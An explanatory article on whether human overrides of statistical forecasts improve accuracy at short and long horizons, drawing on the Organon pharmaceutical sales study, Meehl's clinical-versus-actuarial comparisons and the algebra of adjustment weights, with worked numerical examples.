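# When a Human Should Override a Model's Forecast, at Short and Long Horizons

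## What does it mean to override a forecast, and what is a horizon?

In many organisations, software calculates a forecast from past data, and then a person reviews it and may change it. At the Dutch drug maker Organon in the mid-2000s, headquarters sent local experts a file each month with twelve forecasts for a product, one for each of the next twelve months. The experts could leave any of them alone or type a different figure over it. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (an SKU, or stock keeping unit, is a single product as a warehouse counts it), studied Organon's records for 37 countries and found that the experts had changed about 95% of the forecasts. Researchers have studied forecasts of sales, company earnings, the economy, weather and world events to find out whether such changes help, and whether the answer depends on how far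 ahead the forecast is.

The *model forecast* is the number or probability that a statistical or AI model produces before any person changes it. Its *horizon*, or lead time, is the time between making the forecast and the moment it is about. In January's file the figure for March has a horizon of two months; February's file brings a new figure for the same March, with a horizon of one. What counts as far depends on the field. Franses and Legerstee call one to three months short and ten to twelve months long, while a weather forecaster thinks in hours and days. (The *task time horizon* of an AI agent is a different quantity: the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a stated probability.)

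If the model forecasts 110 for March and the planner replaces that with 119, the replacement is an *override* and the difference, +9, is the *adjustment*. The adjustment doesn't show how the planner arrived at 119. Franses and Legerstee cite a survey in which about half of the experts said they ignored the model's forecasts when making their own.

An *override right* is a rule about who may override a model, on what, by how much and on what grounds. Organon's experts had about the widest right possible, since they could change any forecast as they saw fit. A narrower right might let a planner change only the next three months, by at most 20%, with a written reason. *Deference* means letting the other party's judgment stand. A planner who leaves the model's forecast alone defers to the model, and an AI system that accepts a person's correction defers to the person. An untouched forecast is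 only weak evidence that the planner trusts the model. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined four British-based supply-chain companies. Forecasters adjusted 75% of the model forecasts on average, but only about 8% at the retailer, where four people faced more than 26,000 forecasts a week and probably had no time for the rest.

### Why far forecasts drift towards the average

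The twelve numbers in the planner's file are not twelve of the same thing. Suppose that a product's sales hover around an average of 100, and that each month keeps half of the previous month's departure from that average, plus a shock that nobody can predict. This month sales were 140, which is 40 too many. The best forecast for next month keeps 20 of the 40 and comes to 120. For the month after it is 110, then 105. In general the forecast for *h* months ahead is

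100 + 40 × 0.5^*h*,

which by month twelve gives 100.01. Had this month's sales been 60 instead of 140, the near forecasts would have looked very different (80, 90, 95) and the twelfth would still have been 100 to the nearest unit. The far end of the file is the historical average under another name.

The forecast drifts toward the average because this month's figure carries almost no information about sales a year from now, not because the software is faulty. Statisticians call such a series stationary, meaning that its average and variability stay the same over time, and this drift is particular to stationary series. If sales wander with no level to return to, the best forecast at every horizon is the latest value. If they follow a steady trend, the forecasts follow the trend line.

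The drift suggests where a person might add something. Franses and Legerstee (2007), in *Experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts*, an earlier version of the Organon study, conjectured that expertise should help most in the nearest and farthest months. For the nearest months, the expert may know of events too recent to be in the data, and for the farthest, the expert may foresee a trend that a forecast heading back to the average will miss. A far forecast of 100 also assumes that the average will still be 100. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, warns that statistical rules lose accuracy quickly in practice as the people or things they describe change, unless someone keeps refitting them.

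### Measuring the error

To tell whether the planner's changes helped, we have to wait for the outcomes and compare them with the forecasts. Here are the first three months of the file, with invented changes and outcomes. *Model error* is the outcome minus the model forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Months ahead | Model forecast | Planner's forecast | Outcome | Model error | Planner's error |
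|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 129 | 132 | +12 | +3 |
| 2 | 110 | 119 | 104 | −6 | −15 |
| 3 | 105 | 102 | 99 | −6 | −3 |

In month two the planner raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin call this a wrong-sided adjustment, and even a small one makes the error larger. In their example, someone raises a forecast of 600 to 650, and actual sales are 580.

The *mean absolute error* averages the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs. It is 8 for the model and 7 for the planner, so the planner does better. The *mean squared error* squares each error before averaging, which penalises large errors most. It is 72 for the model and 81 for the planner, so the planner does worse, entirely because of one miss of 15. Neither ranking is the true one; a company that can absorb small misses but not a big one should use the mean squared error.

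The *mean absolute percentage error* divides each error by the outcome before averaging, so a company can combine products that sell by the dozen with products that sell by the thousand. Here it is 7.0% for the model and 6.6% for the planner. It makes sense only for quantities that have a natural zero and stay well above it, as DHIS2, a health-data platform, teaches in its forecasting course. If a product sells one unit against a forecast of four, the error is 300%, and a few such cases can dominate the average.

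Mean squared error also splits into two parts, the square of the average error and the variance of the errors around that average. The model's errors average zero, so its 72 is all variance. The planner's average −5, which gives 25 + 56 = 81. Subtracting 5 from every figure the planner entered would have reduced the planner's mean squared error to 56, below the model's 72. Over a long record, the average error estimates *bias*, the predictable part of a forecaster's error. Three months are far too few to estimate bias, but the same arithmetic applies to longer records.

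Whether an error of 8 is good depends on how hard the series is to forecast, so forecasters compare it with the error of a crude baseline. *Skill* is the share of the baseline's mean squared error that a forecast removes, or one minus the ratio of the forecast's mean squared error to the baseline's. A common baseline is "no change", which here means forecasting 140 for every month. Its mean squared error is 1,014, and the model's skill against it is 0.93. Against a baseline of always forecasting the average, 100, the model's skill is 0.79.

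How a model's skill changes with horizon depends heavily on the baseline. Over many months of a series like this one, the model's skill against the average falls from 25% at one month to 6% at two and under 2% at three, because its forecast approaches the average. Its skill against "no change" rises from 25% to 38% to 44% over the same horizons, because the "no change" forecast gets worse faster than the model's does. So two people can calculate skill correctly and still disagree, one reporting that the model is useless beyond two months and the other that it improves at longer horizons.

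*Forecast value added* is the fall in error from one step of a forecasting process to the next. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, gives an example in which the no-change forecast has a percentage error of 50%, the statistical forecast 40% and the forecast after a manager's override 42%. The model added ten percentage points of value and the override removed two. The measure is useful when several people adjust a forecast in turn. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* describes how, in Australia, a technical committee and then a committee of industry and government experts adjusted model forecasts of tourist numbers. Calculating the value added by each round would show which ones reduced the error. Gilliland warns that small differences may be due to luck. Whether an override adds value can also depend on the error measure. In the planner's case, the override lowers mean absolute error by 1 but raises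 mean squared error by 9.

This assumes that the person and the model were predicting the same thing. At the retailer Fildes and Goodwin studied, upward changes appeared to make forecasts much worse, raising the percentage error from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock to hold. If the model predicted demand of 500, they might enter 550 so that the shelves would be empty only in an extreme week. That is a sensible stock level but a poor forecast of sales, and the company called both kinds of figure "forecasts".

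### The broken leg

The best-known case for overruling a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' judgment with statistical prediction. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for broken legs, so anyone who knows about his would be right to lower the probability to nearly zero.

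Planners also learn facts like Glotz's broken leg, such as that a rival's factory has burned down and orders will double next month. Which forecasts such a fact should change depends on the fact. Glotz's leg is decisive for this Friday, matters less for a Friday in two months and is irrelevant to one next year. But a planner who knows that a patent expires in ten months has a reason to change the forecasts for months ten to twelve, but not for the first nine.

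Meehl did not think the case gave clinicians a general licence to override forecasts. Someone still has to count how often they are right when they say that a case is different, and so, he wrote, "always the actuary will have the final word". The required success rate can be high. Suppose a friend of Glotz sometimes cuts the 90% forecast to zero, and forecasts are scored by squared error. The override reduces the error by 0.81 if Glotz stays at home and increases it by 0.99 if he goes to the cinema. The friend therefore has to be right in more than 55% of these overrides to reduce the total error, although Glotz ordinarily stays at home on only one Friday in ten.

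Clinicians did badly in the early comparisons. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted the outcomes of 3,000 paroles in Illinois by counting how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades using test scores, questionnaires and an interview. An equation with only an aptitude score and the high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

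By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the formula had done at least as well as the clinicians in essentially all of them. Grove and Meehl later gathered 136. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. "Clearly better" meant a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50%. The eight studies had no obvious feature in common that would show when to prefer human judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full published analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

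Recht thinks the result is true almost by definition. Suppose 90% of the cases that look identical in the recorded data turn out one way. If the forecaster must give them all the same probability of that outcome, and is scored by average squared error, the best probability is 0.9, which can be found by counting. A clinician with the same data can at most match a good count.

The argument is sound, but it does not apply to the broken leg, which is a fact outside the recorded data. Defenders of overrides should worry instead that in most of the studies Grove and Meehl collected, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and they still seldom predicted better. Extra information is evidently not enough if the person weighs it badly. However, most of these studies compared a person's prediction with a formula's, whereas a planner starts from the model's number and only has to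 decide whether to change it.

### Who has the last word

When the planner forecasts 119 and the model forecasts 110, the company needs a rule for which figure to send to the factory. At Organon, the planner's figure took precedence, so the factory would get 119.

Or the company can average the two and send 114.5. Over the three months in the table, the averages have a mean squared error of about 62, better than the model's 72 and the planner's 81, because averaging reduces each one's largest error. Their mean absolute error is 7.5, halfway between the model's and the planner's. Averaging works for quantities but helps less with yes-or-no decisions. Grove and Meehl dismiss the reply that clinicians "use both" methods, because if the equation favours a dental-school applicant and the dean's committee does not, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant.

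The model can also make the final forecast while using human judgments as inputs. In 1941 the psychologist Phyllis Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were the impressions of psychiatric staff, some of them very loose, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale combined the items using fixed weights. It identified 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists' own overall judgments.

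## When does a human change make a forecast more accurate?

Over the three months in the planner's file, the average of the two forecasts had a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone. A few lines of algebra show why this happened and exactly when a person's change improves a model's forecast.

### The adjustment slope

Call the model error *e* and the adjustment *A*. If the company uses the planner's figure, the error that remains is *e* − *A*. If it applies only a fraction *w* of the adjustment, the remaining error is *e* − *wA*, and its square is

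*e*² − 2*wAe* + *w*²*A*².

The first term is the model's own squared error, so the other two terms are the effect of the adjustment. With E[ ] standing for the average over many forecasts, the change in mean squared error is

*w*²E[*A*²] − 2*w*E[*Ae*].

The first part is always positive, because moving a forecast adds error unless something offsets it. The second part is that offset, and it is large when the planner tends to raise forecasts that were too low and lower ones that were too high.

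The *adjustment slope* is the ratio *b* = E[*Ae*]/E[*A*²]. On a graph of model errors against adjustments, it is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. If *b* is 0.4, a planner who adds 10 units to a forecast should expect sales to exceed the model's figure by only 4. Giving the adjustment a weight *w* changes the mean squared error by E[*A*²] × *w*(*w* − 2*b*), so the error falls only when *w* is between 0 and 2*b*. A full override (*w* = 1) therefore helps only if *b* exceeds 1/2, while half the adjustment helps if *b* exceeds 1/4. The best weight is *b*, which lowers the mean squared error by *b*²E[*A*²].

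Suppose E[*A*²] is 100 and E[*Ae*] is 40, so the slope is 0.4. Making the full adjustment raises the mean squared error by 100 − 80 = 20. Making half the adjustment lowers it by 40 − 25 = 15, and the best weight, 0.4, lowers it by 32 − 16 = 16. Halving the adjustments therefore achieves nearly all of the possible improvement. In general, half an adjustment gives a lower mean squared error than a full one whenever the slope is below 3/4.

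The planner's file follows the same pattern. The adjustments were +9, +9 and −3, so E[*A*²] is 57. E[*Ae*] is 24, which gives a slope of 24/57, or 0.42. This is why the full override made the forecasts less accurate and averaging improved them.

A human change makes a single forecast more accurate if it is in the right direction and less than twice the model's error, so a planner can overshoot the outcome and still improve the forecast. *Bracketing* means that the model's forecast and the person's fall on opposite sides of the outcome. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) counted such cases among pharmaceutical sales forecasts by about fifty experts. At the nearest horizons, about 35% of the experts' forecasts had moved in the wrong direction, and about 27% bracketed the outcome with the model's. Most of the rest had moved towards the outcome without passing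 it.

A planner whose slope is below 1/2 may still know something useful but react to it too strongly. Halving every adjustment doubles the slope, although the planner has learned nothing new. The largest gain from multiplying every adjustment by a fixed weight depends only on how strongly the adjustments correlate with the model's errors. If the model's mean squared error in the example is 100, that limit is 16%, whatever the size of the adjustments.

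Constant optimism also lowers the slope. Removing the planner's average excess of 5 would raise the slope in the file from 0.42 to 0.75, enough for a full override to help.

### Estimating the slope

A company that keeps both sets of forecasts can estimate the slope by regression. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, did something similar with monthly records from two distributors of consumer goods. They related the error left after each adjustment to the adjustment itself, and divided both by the model's average absolute error for that product so that they could analyze products with very different sales volumes together. A straight line through one company's data would have come very close to "50% model, 50% manager", a rule that Blattberg and Hoch proposed in 1990. That puts the slope near 1/2, where a full override makes no difference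 to the mean squared error. The true relationship was curved, and larger adjustments left larger predictable errors. Davydenko and colleagues fitted a curved correction to about 80% of the records. On the rest, it cut the average scaled error of the adjusted forecasts from 0.95 to 0.83.

But few planners have thousands of records. In the example with a slope of 0.4 and a model mean squared error of 100, 25 monthly forecasts would give the slope a standard error of about 0.18. The true slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.77, so the company couldn't tell whether full overrides help or harm. Evidence is even scarcer at long horizons. At Organon, Franses and Legerstee had 25 monthly outcomes for one-month forecasts but only 14 for twelve-month forecasts. Successive twelve-month errors also overlap, with one surprise affecting many of them, so the 14 outcomes provide less evidence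 than 14 independent ones would.

Forecasters who combine several models have the same problem. Bates and Granger worked out error-minimising weights in 1969, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that ordinary regression can estimate them. But estimated weights generally fail to beat a plain average, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes this partly to variability in the underlying models, which can easily swamp the effect of changing the weights. A planner with a short record is probably better off using a weight of one half than one estimated to two decimal places.

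A more cautious approach is to choose a weight that can't raise the mean squared error. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse this for a person deciding how far to move their own forecast towards an AI's. The roles are reversed, but the algebra is the same. If the person knows the slope exactly and it isn't zero, some weight will reduce the error. If they know only a range for the slope, there may be no weight that is sure to help. Suppose E[*A*²] is again 100 and the slope is between 0.1 and 0.7. A weight of 0.4 could lower the mean squared error by 40 or raise it by 8. A weight of 0.1 is sure to lower it, but perhaps by only 1.

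Byun and Wilder show that a guaranteed gain in accuracy is possible if the AI's forecasts have at least a known minimum relation to the outcome and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. When their errors are positively correlated, the second forecast partly repeats the mistakes of the first, so the guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person.

### Information, bias and noise

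The slope shows whether adjustments work, but not why. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to separate the possible reasons. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With no other information, the right answer is 0.25, which has a mean squared error of 0.1875.

A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair gives a probability of 0.25 that two tosses will both land heads. If the forecaster learns how the first toss landed, the forecast becomes 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head, and this information lowers the mean squared error by 0.0625. If the forecaster instead hears about an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, the forecast still moves to 0 or 0.5, but this noise raises the mean squared error by 0.0625. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so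 always forecasts 0.36, is biased.

Satopää and colleagues also describe a forecaster who hears two results, only one of which belongs to the game, and trusts both. This forecaster says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The information reduces the error by 0.0625, as before, but the noise adds 0.125, so the forecasts are less accurate than a constant 0.25. Their slope is 1/3. A full override would do harm even though the forecaster has useful information, but moving halfway from 0.25 to each forecast would improve accuracy.

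De Silva and Thesmar (2021), in *Noise in Expectations*, apply the same division to ordinary quantities. Their subject is company earnings, but the reasoning applies to any forecast. They split the outcome into a part *x* that the model's data can predict, a part *z* that only the person's extra information can predict, and a remainder *u* that nobody can. The model forecasts *x*, so its error is *z* + *u*. The person forecasts *g* + *z* + *n*, where *g* is the person's own reading of the model's data and *n* is noise. The person's error is therefore (*x* − *g*) + *u* − *n*. The *z* has gone, because the person took it into account. After squaring and averaging, the cross terms vanish and the result is

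human error = model error − information advantage + squared bias + noise,

where both errors are mean squared errors. The *information advantage* is the variance of *z*, the squared bias is the average of (*x* − *g*)², and the noise is the variance of *n*. A person can have zero average error and still be biased in this sense, for instance by being too hopeful about new products and too gloomy about old ones.

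The adjustment is the person's forecast minus the model's, or (*g* − *x*) + *z* + *n*. Only the *z* in it is related to the model error, so E[*Ae*] equals the information advantage, and the slope is

*b* = information advantage / (information advantage + squared bias + noise).

A full override helps if the information advantage is larger than the squared bias and noise together. In the example with a slope of 0.4, the information reduces the squared error by 40, but the bias and noise add 60, so a full override increases the error by 20. Applying the best weight reduces the error by only 16, rather than 40, because it shrinks the information along with the bias and noise. If 25 of the 60 were bias and the planner could learn to avoid it, the slope would rise to 0.53 and a full override would make the forecast more accurate.

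The identity depends on several assumptions. The person must have all the information that the model uses, and the model must make the best possible forecast from it. The noise must be unrelated to the outcome and to anything the person or the model knows. The person must also use private information without bias, which de Silva and Thesmar call their most restrictive assumption. Someone who reacts to private information twice as strongly as they should has a slope of 1/2 even with no other faults, so the override does not improve accuracy.

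The first two assumptions also affect what the terms mean. A planner who never looks at the sales history will appear "biased", though the real fault is neglect. A poor model makes the person look better informed than they are, because facts that a good model would have used count as the person's private knowledge. De Silva and Thesmar compared analysts with machine-learning forecasts because a simpler model would have exaggerated the analysts' information advantage.

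### How the terms move with the horizon

Suppose the planner learns that a hospital group will buy 10 extra packs next month, and that the effect will halve every month after that. The planner adds 10 to all twelve monthly forecasts. On average, the model will be too low by 10 in the first month, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third, so the slope of these adjustments is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. The override improves accuracy in the first month, leaves it unchanged in the second and reduces it from the third month on. If the planner had instead learned that a competitor was leaving the market for good, raising sales by 10 packs every month, the same adjustments would have had a slope of 1 in all twelve months.

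So the planner has to judge both how large a change is and how long it will last. Statistical corrections involve the same choice. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* contrasts two of them. Intercept correction treats the latest forecast error as a sign that the average has changed. The other method uses past errors to estimate how much of an error carries over to the next period.

It isn't obvious in advance whether the information advantage shrinks at longer horizons, and estimates differ even for the same kind of forecast. De Silva and Thesmar estimated in a 2021 paper that analysts' advantage was about the same one, two and three years ahead, but in the published version of *Noise in Expectations* (2024) they report that it "decays rapidly".

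The slope also depends on how much the model leaves unexplained. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) considers a forecaster who has public data and one independent, noisy estimate of the same quantity. If *P* is the variance that remains after using the public data and *ν* is the variance of the noise in the estimate, the estimate should get a weight of *P*/(*P* + *ν*). The adjustment slope is the same for a person who ignores the model and enters an independent estimate, as about half of the surveyed experts said they did.

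In the stationary series from the first section, the model's mean squared error grows by only a third between month one and month twelve, say from 60 to 80. A planner whose own estimates have a noise variance of 40 for next month and 120 for next year would have a slope of 0.6 for next month and 0.4 for next year. If the company then buys better software that halves the model's mean squared error for next month to 30, the slope for next month falls to 0.43. A full override for next month would then make the forecast less accurate, even though the planner's estimates are as good as before.

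Theories disagree about whether the noise in people's forecasts grows or shrinks with the horizon. In many economic models, people receive noisy signals but know that the series returns to its average. They rely less on the signals for distant dates, so their noise shrinks. In a series that keeps half of each month's departure from the average, the noise would fall by three quarters with every extra month. De Silva and Thesmar propose the opposite for earnings analysts. They describe a forecast as a mixture of the best available prediction and a "cognitive default", a rough first guess that draws on the current figure and varies for no good reason. People give the default more weight when the future is harder to predict. If that weight doubles, the noise and the bias it contributes both quadruple.

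When sales may have a trend, changing the forecast can remove or add the most error in the far months. Suppose sales have begun to grow by 2 a month while the model still forecasts a return to the old average. Missing the trend adds an error of 2 in month one and 24 in month twelve, or 4 and 576 when squared. A planner who spots the trend can remove all of that error, but people also see trends that aren't there. If a planner adds a trend of 2 a month and is right with probability *p*, with no trend otherwise, the slope is *p* at every horizon. The planner has to be right more than half the time in both months, but a wrong change adds 144 times as much squared error in month twelve as in month one.

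A forecast may need to be raised in one part of the horizon and lowered in another. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes an AI system that adjusts a base forecast much as a planner would. The paper reports that in some cases on data from PJM, an American electricity market, the forecast needed both kinds of correction but the system mostly pushed it one way. The information available at the time gave no clear sign that the direction should change. A planner who raises all twelve months because of one large order next month may make the same mistake if the customer is only stocking up early.

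### Are people most useful at the two ends?

Franses and Legerstee conjectured in 2007 that experts help most in the nearest and farthest months. In terms of the identity, the experts' information advantage would be U-shaped, because knowledge of recent events loses value as the horizon lengthens, while knowledge of a new trend gains it. There is also reason to expect the software's far forecasts to be weak, because it usually chooses a model's parameters to minimise errors one step ahead, which doesn't guarantee good forecasts a year out. Franses and Legerstee found no earlier literature on the question and described their analysis as exploratory.

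The conjecture is plausible, but it depends on noise and bias staying fairly level across horizons. Suppose a recent event adds 8 units to sales in month one and half as much each month after that, while an unrelated trend adds 1 unit a month. An expert who knows about both has an information advantage of about 65 in month one, 13 in month three and 144 in month twelve. If squared bias and noise total 30 at every horizon, the expert improves the forecast in months one and twelve but makes it worse in month three, which gives the U shape. If their total instead starts at 12 and grows by 12 a month, the expert still improves the forecast in month one but no longer does in month twelve.

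Experts with only one kind of information may not show a U-shaped pattern. In the invented figures below, one planner learns of large orders before the software has data on them, and another is good at spotting new trends.

| Planner (invented) | Months ahead | Information advantage | Squared bias | Noise | Slope | Change in mean squared error from a full override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears of orders early | 1 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 0.67 | −30 |
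| Hears of orders early | 12 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 0.10 | +40 |
| Spots new trends | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | +10 |
| Spots new trends | 12 | 120 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 | −40 |

The first planner should override the model for month one but not for month twelve, and the second should do the reverse. The first planner's full overrides help in month one and do considerable harm in month twelve, but a company that pooled the two horizons would calculate a slope of 0.46 and conclude that they do slight harm. Halving the adjustments would produce more accurate forecasts than the full overrides in all four rows, though in the second row the model's own forecast would still be more accurate.

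### What squared error leaves out

For some decisions, mean squared error is the right measure of loss. De Silva and Thesmar describe a risk-averse investor who buys shares according to forecast earnings, and whose loss from imperfect forecasts is exactly proportional to the mean squared error. Most planners' losses don't follow that pattern. For example, a pharmacy loses more by running out of a drug than by having a few packs left over.

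Suppose sales are equally likely to be 90 or 110, each missing unit costs 3, and each surplus unit costs 1. A forecast of 100 has a mean squared error of 100, and if the company stocks that amount, its average cost is 20. A planner who changes the forecast to 110 doubles the mean squared error to 200 but halves the average cost to 10. By the slope test, this planner is biased and should stop. The company could avoid the conflict by keeping the forecast at 100 and deciding separately to stock 110, but if one number has to serve both purposes, the planner's is better. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of five decades of research, cites work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights for combining forecasts also depend strongly on how unequal the two costs are and how lopsided the forecast errors are.

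Yes-or-no decisions depend on the chance of passing a threshold. If a company will build a second production line only when demand is likely to exceed 150, changing the forecast from 110 to 119 may greatly reduce the squared error without affecting the decision. Byun and Wilder point out that news that raises a forecast can even lower the chance of passing the threshold. Suppose the forecast is 110 with a standard deviation of 20, which under a normal distribution gives a 2.3% chance of demand above 150. If new information raises the forecast to 115 but cuts the standard deviation to 14, that chance falls to 0.6%.

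## Do changes to sales forecasts help more in the near or the far months?

Franses and Legerstee tested their U-shape conjecture on the Organon records, where the experts' changes made the typical forecast less accurate at all twelve horizons. By one measure of error, accuracy fell least in the far months. By the other measure, that conclusion depends almost entirely on month twelve.

The records cover monthly sales from October 2004 to October 2006 in seven product categories, with one or two experts per country. Each month the software, a variant of a commercial program called ForecastPro, re-estimated its models from past sales alone. The experts knew that it used nothing else, so they had some reason to think they could improve on it. They changed nearly all the forecasts at every horizon, often drastically. The average gap between the expert's figure and the model's rose from 71% of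 the model's at one month to 127% at nine, then swung to 80%, 138% and 72% at ten, eleven and twelve. (Products with tiny model forecasts, where a few extra packs are a huge percentage, probably inflate these averages.)

### The losses at each horizon

Franses and Legerstee treated each product category in each country as one case, which gave them 203 cases for forecasts one month ahead and 185 for twelve months ahead. They compared the expert's errors with the model's using the mean absolute percentage error and the root mean squared error, which doesn't divide errors by sales. The table shows the change in error for the median case, first when the company uses the expert's forecast and then when it averages that forecast with the model's. A plus sign means the error rose.

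| Months ahead | Expert's forecast, root mean squared | Expert's forecast, mean absolute | 50-50 average, root mean squared | 50-50 average, mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.3% | +7.6% | −7.0% | −3.0% |
| 2 | +2.6% | +10.1% | −6.3% | −2.0% |
| 3 | +3.1% | +9.2% | −6.4% | −3.0% |
| 4 | +2.8% | +6.8% | −6.8% | −2.8% |
| 5 | +2.9% | +8.7% | −6.4% | −3.0% |
| 6 | +3.0% | +6.1% | −6.2% | −3.6% |
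| 7 | +3.7% | +8.9% | −6.0% | −3.0% |
| 8 | +4.7% | +7.8% | −6.1% | −3.1% |
| 9 | +1.6% | +5.6% | −7.1% | −4.1% |
| 10 | +2.8% | +4.2% | −5.9% | −5.0% |
| 11 | +3.3% | +5.5% | −6.4% | −5.4% |
| 12 | +0.2% | +1.0% | −8.5% | −7.2% |

Franses and Legerstee conclude that changes to sales forecasts do the least harm at distant horizons, but the evidence for this depends largely on month twelve. On the root mean squared measure, the loss was 2.3% at month one, 4.7% at month eight and 0.2% at month twelve. Months ten and eleven were both slightly worse than month one. Franses and Legerstee fitted a curve to the twelve medians and found a U shape with its lowest point at about month six. Refitting without month twelve cuts the coefficient that measures the bend from 0.060 to 0.027, with a standard error of 0.028, so the other eleven months give no good evidence of a curve.

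Experts who were good at spotting trends should have done nearly as well at month eleven as at month twelve, but these experts did not. If the model misses a steady trend, the squared error from missing it is already 84% as large at month eleven as at month twelve.

The mean absolute measure fits the claim better. The medians average 9.0% for months one to three, 7.3% for months four to nine and 3.6% for months ten to twelve, or 4.9% for the last group without month twelve. On this measure, the changes did the least harm in the far months, but the results don't form a U because the harm was greatest in the near months.

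Each percentage loss is measured against the model's own error at that horizon, so a smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Suppose the model's typical error is 60 packs at one month and 80 at twelve. An expert who adds 3 packs of error at each horizon makes the one-month forecast 5% worse and the twelve-month forecast 3.75% worse.

The horizons also cover different periods. Outcomes for the one-month forecasts start in October 2004, but those for the twelve-month forecasts start in September 2005. If the experts did better in the second year, the far months would look better for that reason. Comparing all twelve horizons over the same 14 months would remove this problem.

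### What halving the changes did

Averaging the two forecasts reduced the median error at every horizon on both measures. On the root mean squared measure, the reduction was 7.0% at month one, 6.2% at month six and 8.5% at month twelve.

These gains and the losses from full changes together give a rough estimate of the adjustment slope. Set the model's mean squared error at 1. At one month, the full change raises it to 1.023², or about 1.046, while half the change lowers it to 0.930², or about 0.865. In the notation of the previous section,

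E[*A*²] × (1 − 2*b*) = 0.046 and E[*A*²] × (1/4 − *b*) = −0.135,

which gives a slope *b* of about 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.43 at month eight and 0.50 at month twelve. It is only rough, because the median case for full changes need not be the median case for half changes. But slopes just under 1/2 explain how the experts could know something useful and still do harm. They also suggest that halving the changes mattered much more than choosing the right months. Had Organon let its experts override the model only at month twelve, their best horizon, the median forecast would still have become slightly worse.

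Franses and Legerstee's companion paper, *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, also found that a weighted combination was usually the most accurate forecast at all twelve horizons. Experts with more experience, and those who made modest changes, deserved more weight. An organisation could use experience and the size of changes to weight people differently, although the shortage of outcomes described earlier makes it hard to estimate a separate weight for each expert.

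The averages across the cases are far worse than the medians. On the root mean squared measure, the mean loss from full changes was 20% at month one and 304% at month ten. Even the 50-50 forecasts were 140% worse on average at month ten. A small number of very bad cases must be raising these averages, and a 50-50 forecast still includes half of any excessive change.

### When the experts did well

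Franses and Legerstee also looked separately at products for which a statistical test favoured the expert. Among these, the median improvement in root mean squared error grew from 15.5% one month ahead to 17.8% at six months and 22.5% at twelve. They conclude that when experts do better than the model, they do best at distant horizons.

The way they selected the products could produce this pattern by itself. Their test statistic is the number of outcomes multiplied by E[*Ae*], the average product of adjustment and model error, and divided by the expert's mean squared error. At one month there are 25 outcomes and the cutoff is 1.481, so E[*Ae*] must exceed about 6% of the expert's mean squared error. At twelve months there are only 14 outcomes and the cutoff is 1.645, so it must exceed about 12%. A modest gain can therefore pass at one month and fail at twelve, so the products that pass at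 twelve months will tend to show larger gains even if the experts are equally good at both horizons. Chance also has a larger effect in a small sample, and lucky experts can pass the test along with skilful ones.

Another of their analyses includes the unsuccessful expert forecasts as well as the successful ones. They took the part of each expert's forecast that the model's forecast couldn't account for and used regression to test whether it helped explain actual sales. The effect was statistically significant in 52% of cases at month one and 37% at month twelve. After a rough correction for the smaller samples at longer horizons, the figure was about 50% in both months. This is the best evidence from Organon that experts had useful knowledge of the far months about as often as of the near ones.

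The regression result is consistent with the losses in the table because the regression gives each product its own constant, which absorbs any steady optimism or pessimism. An expert who correctly anticipates the ups and downs in sales but always forecasts 50 packs too many would do well in the regression and could still make every forecast worse.

Headquarters used the month-six forecasts for supply planning, and part of the experts' bonus depended on their success at that horizon. In the cases where the expert's contribution was significant, its coefficient was largest relative to the model's at month six. Franses and Legerstee take this as a sign that the experts gave their own views too much weight in the month that mattered most to them. That reading is doubtful, because a coefficient fitted to actual sales measures how much weight the expert's contribution deserved, not how much the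 expert gave it. The accuracy losses at month six were also not unusual. They were close to those at month five on one measure and smaller on the other.

### How percentage errors can mislead

The mean absolute percentage error divides each miss by that month's sales, so it can make a harmless change look damaging. Suppose the model forecasts 100 packs in each of two months and a planner raises both forecasts to 150. Sales turn out to be 180 in the first month and 60 in the second. The model misses by 80 and 40 packs and the planner by 30 and 90, a total of 120 packs each. But the average percentage error is 56% for the model and 83% for the planner, because the planner's large miss came in the month with low sales.

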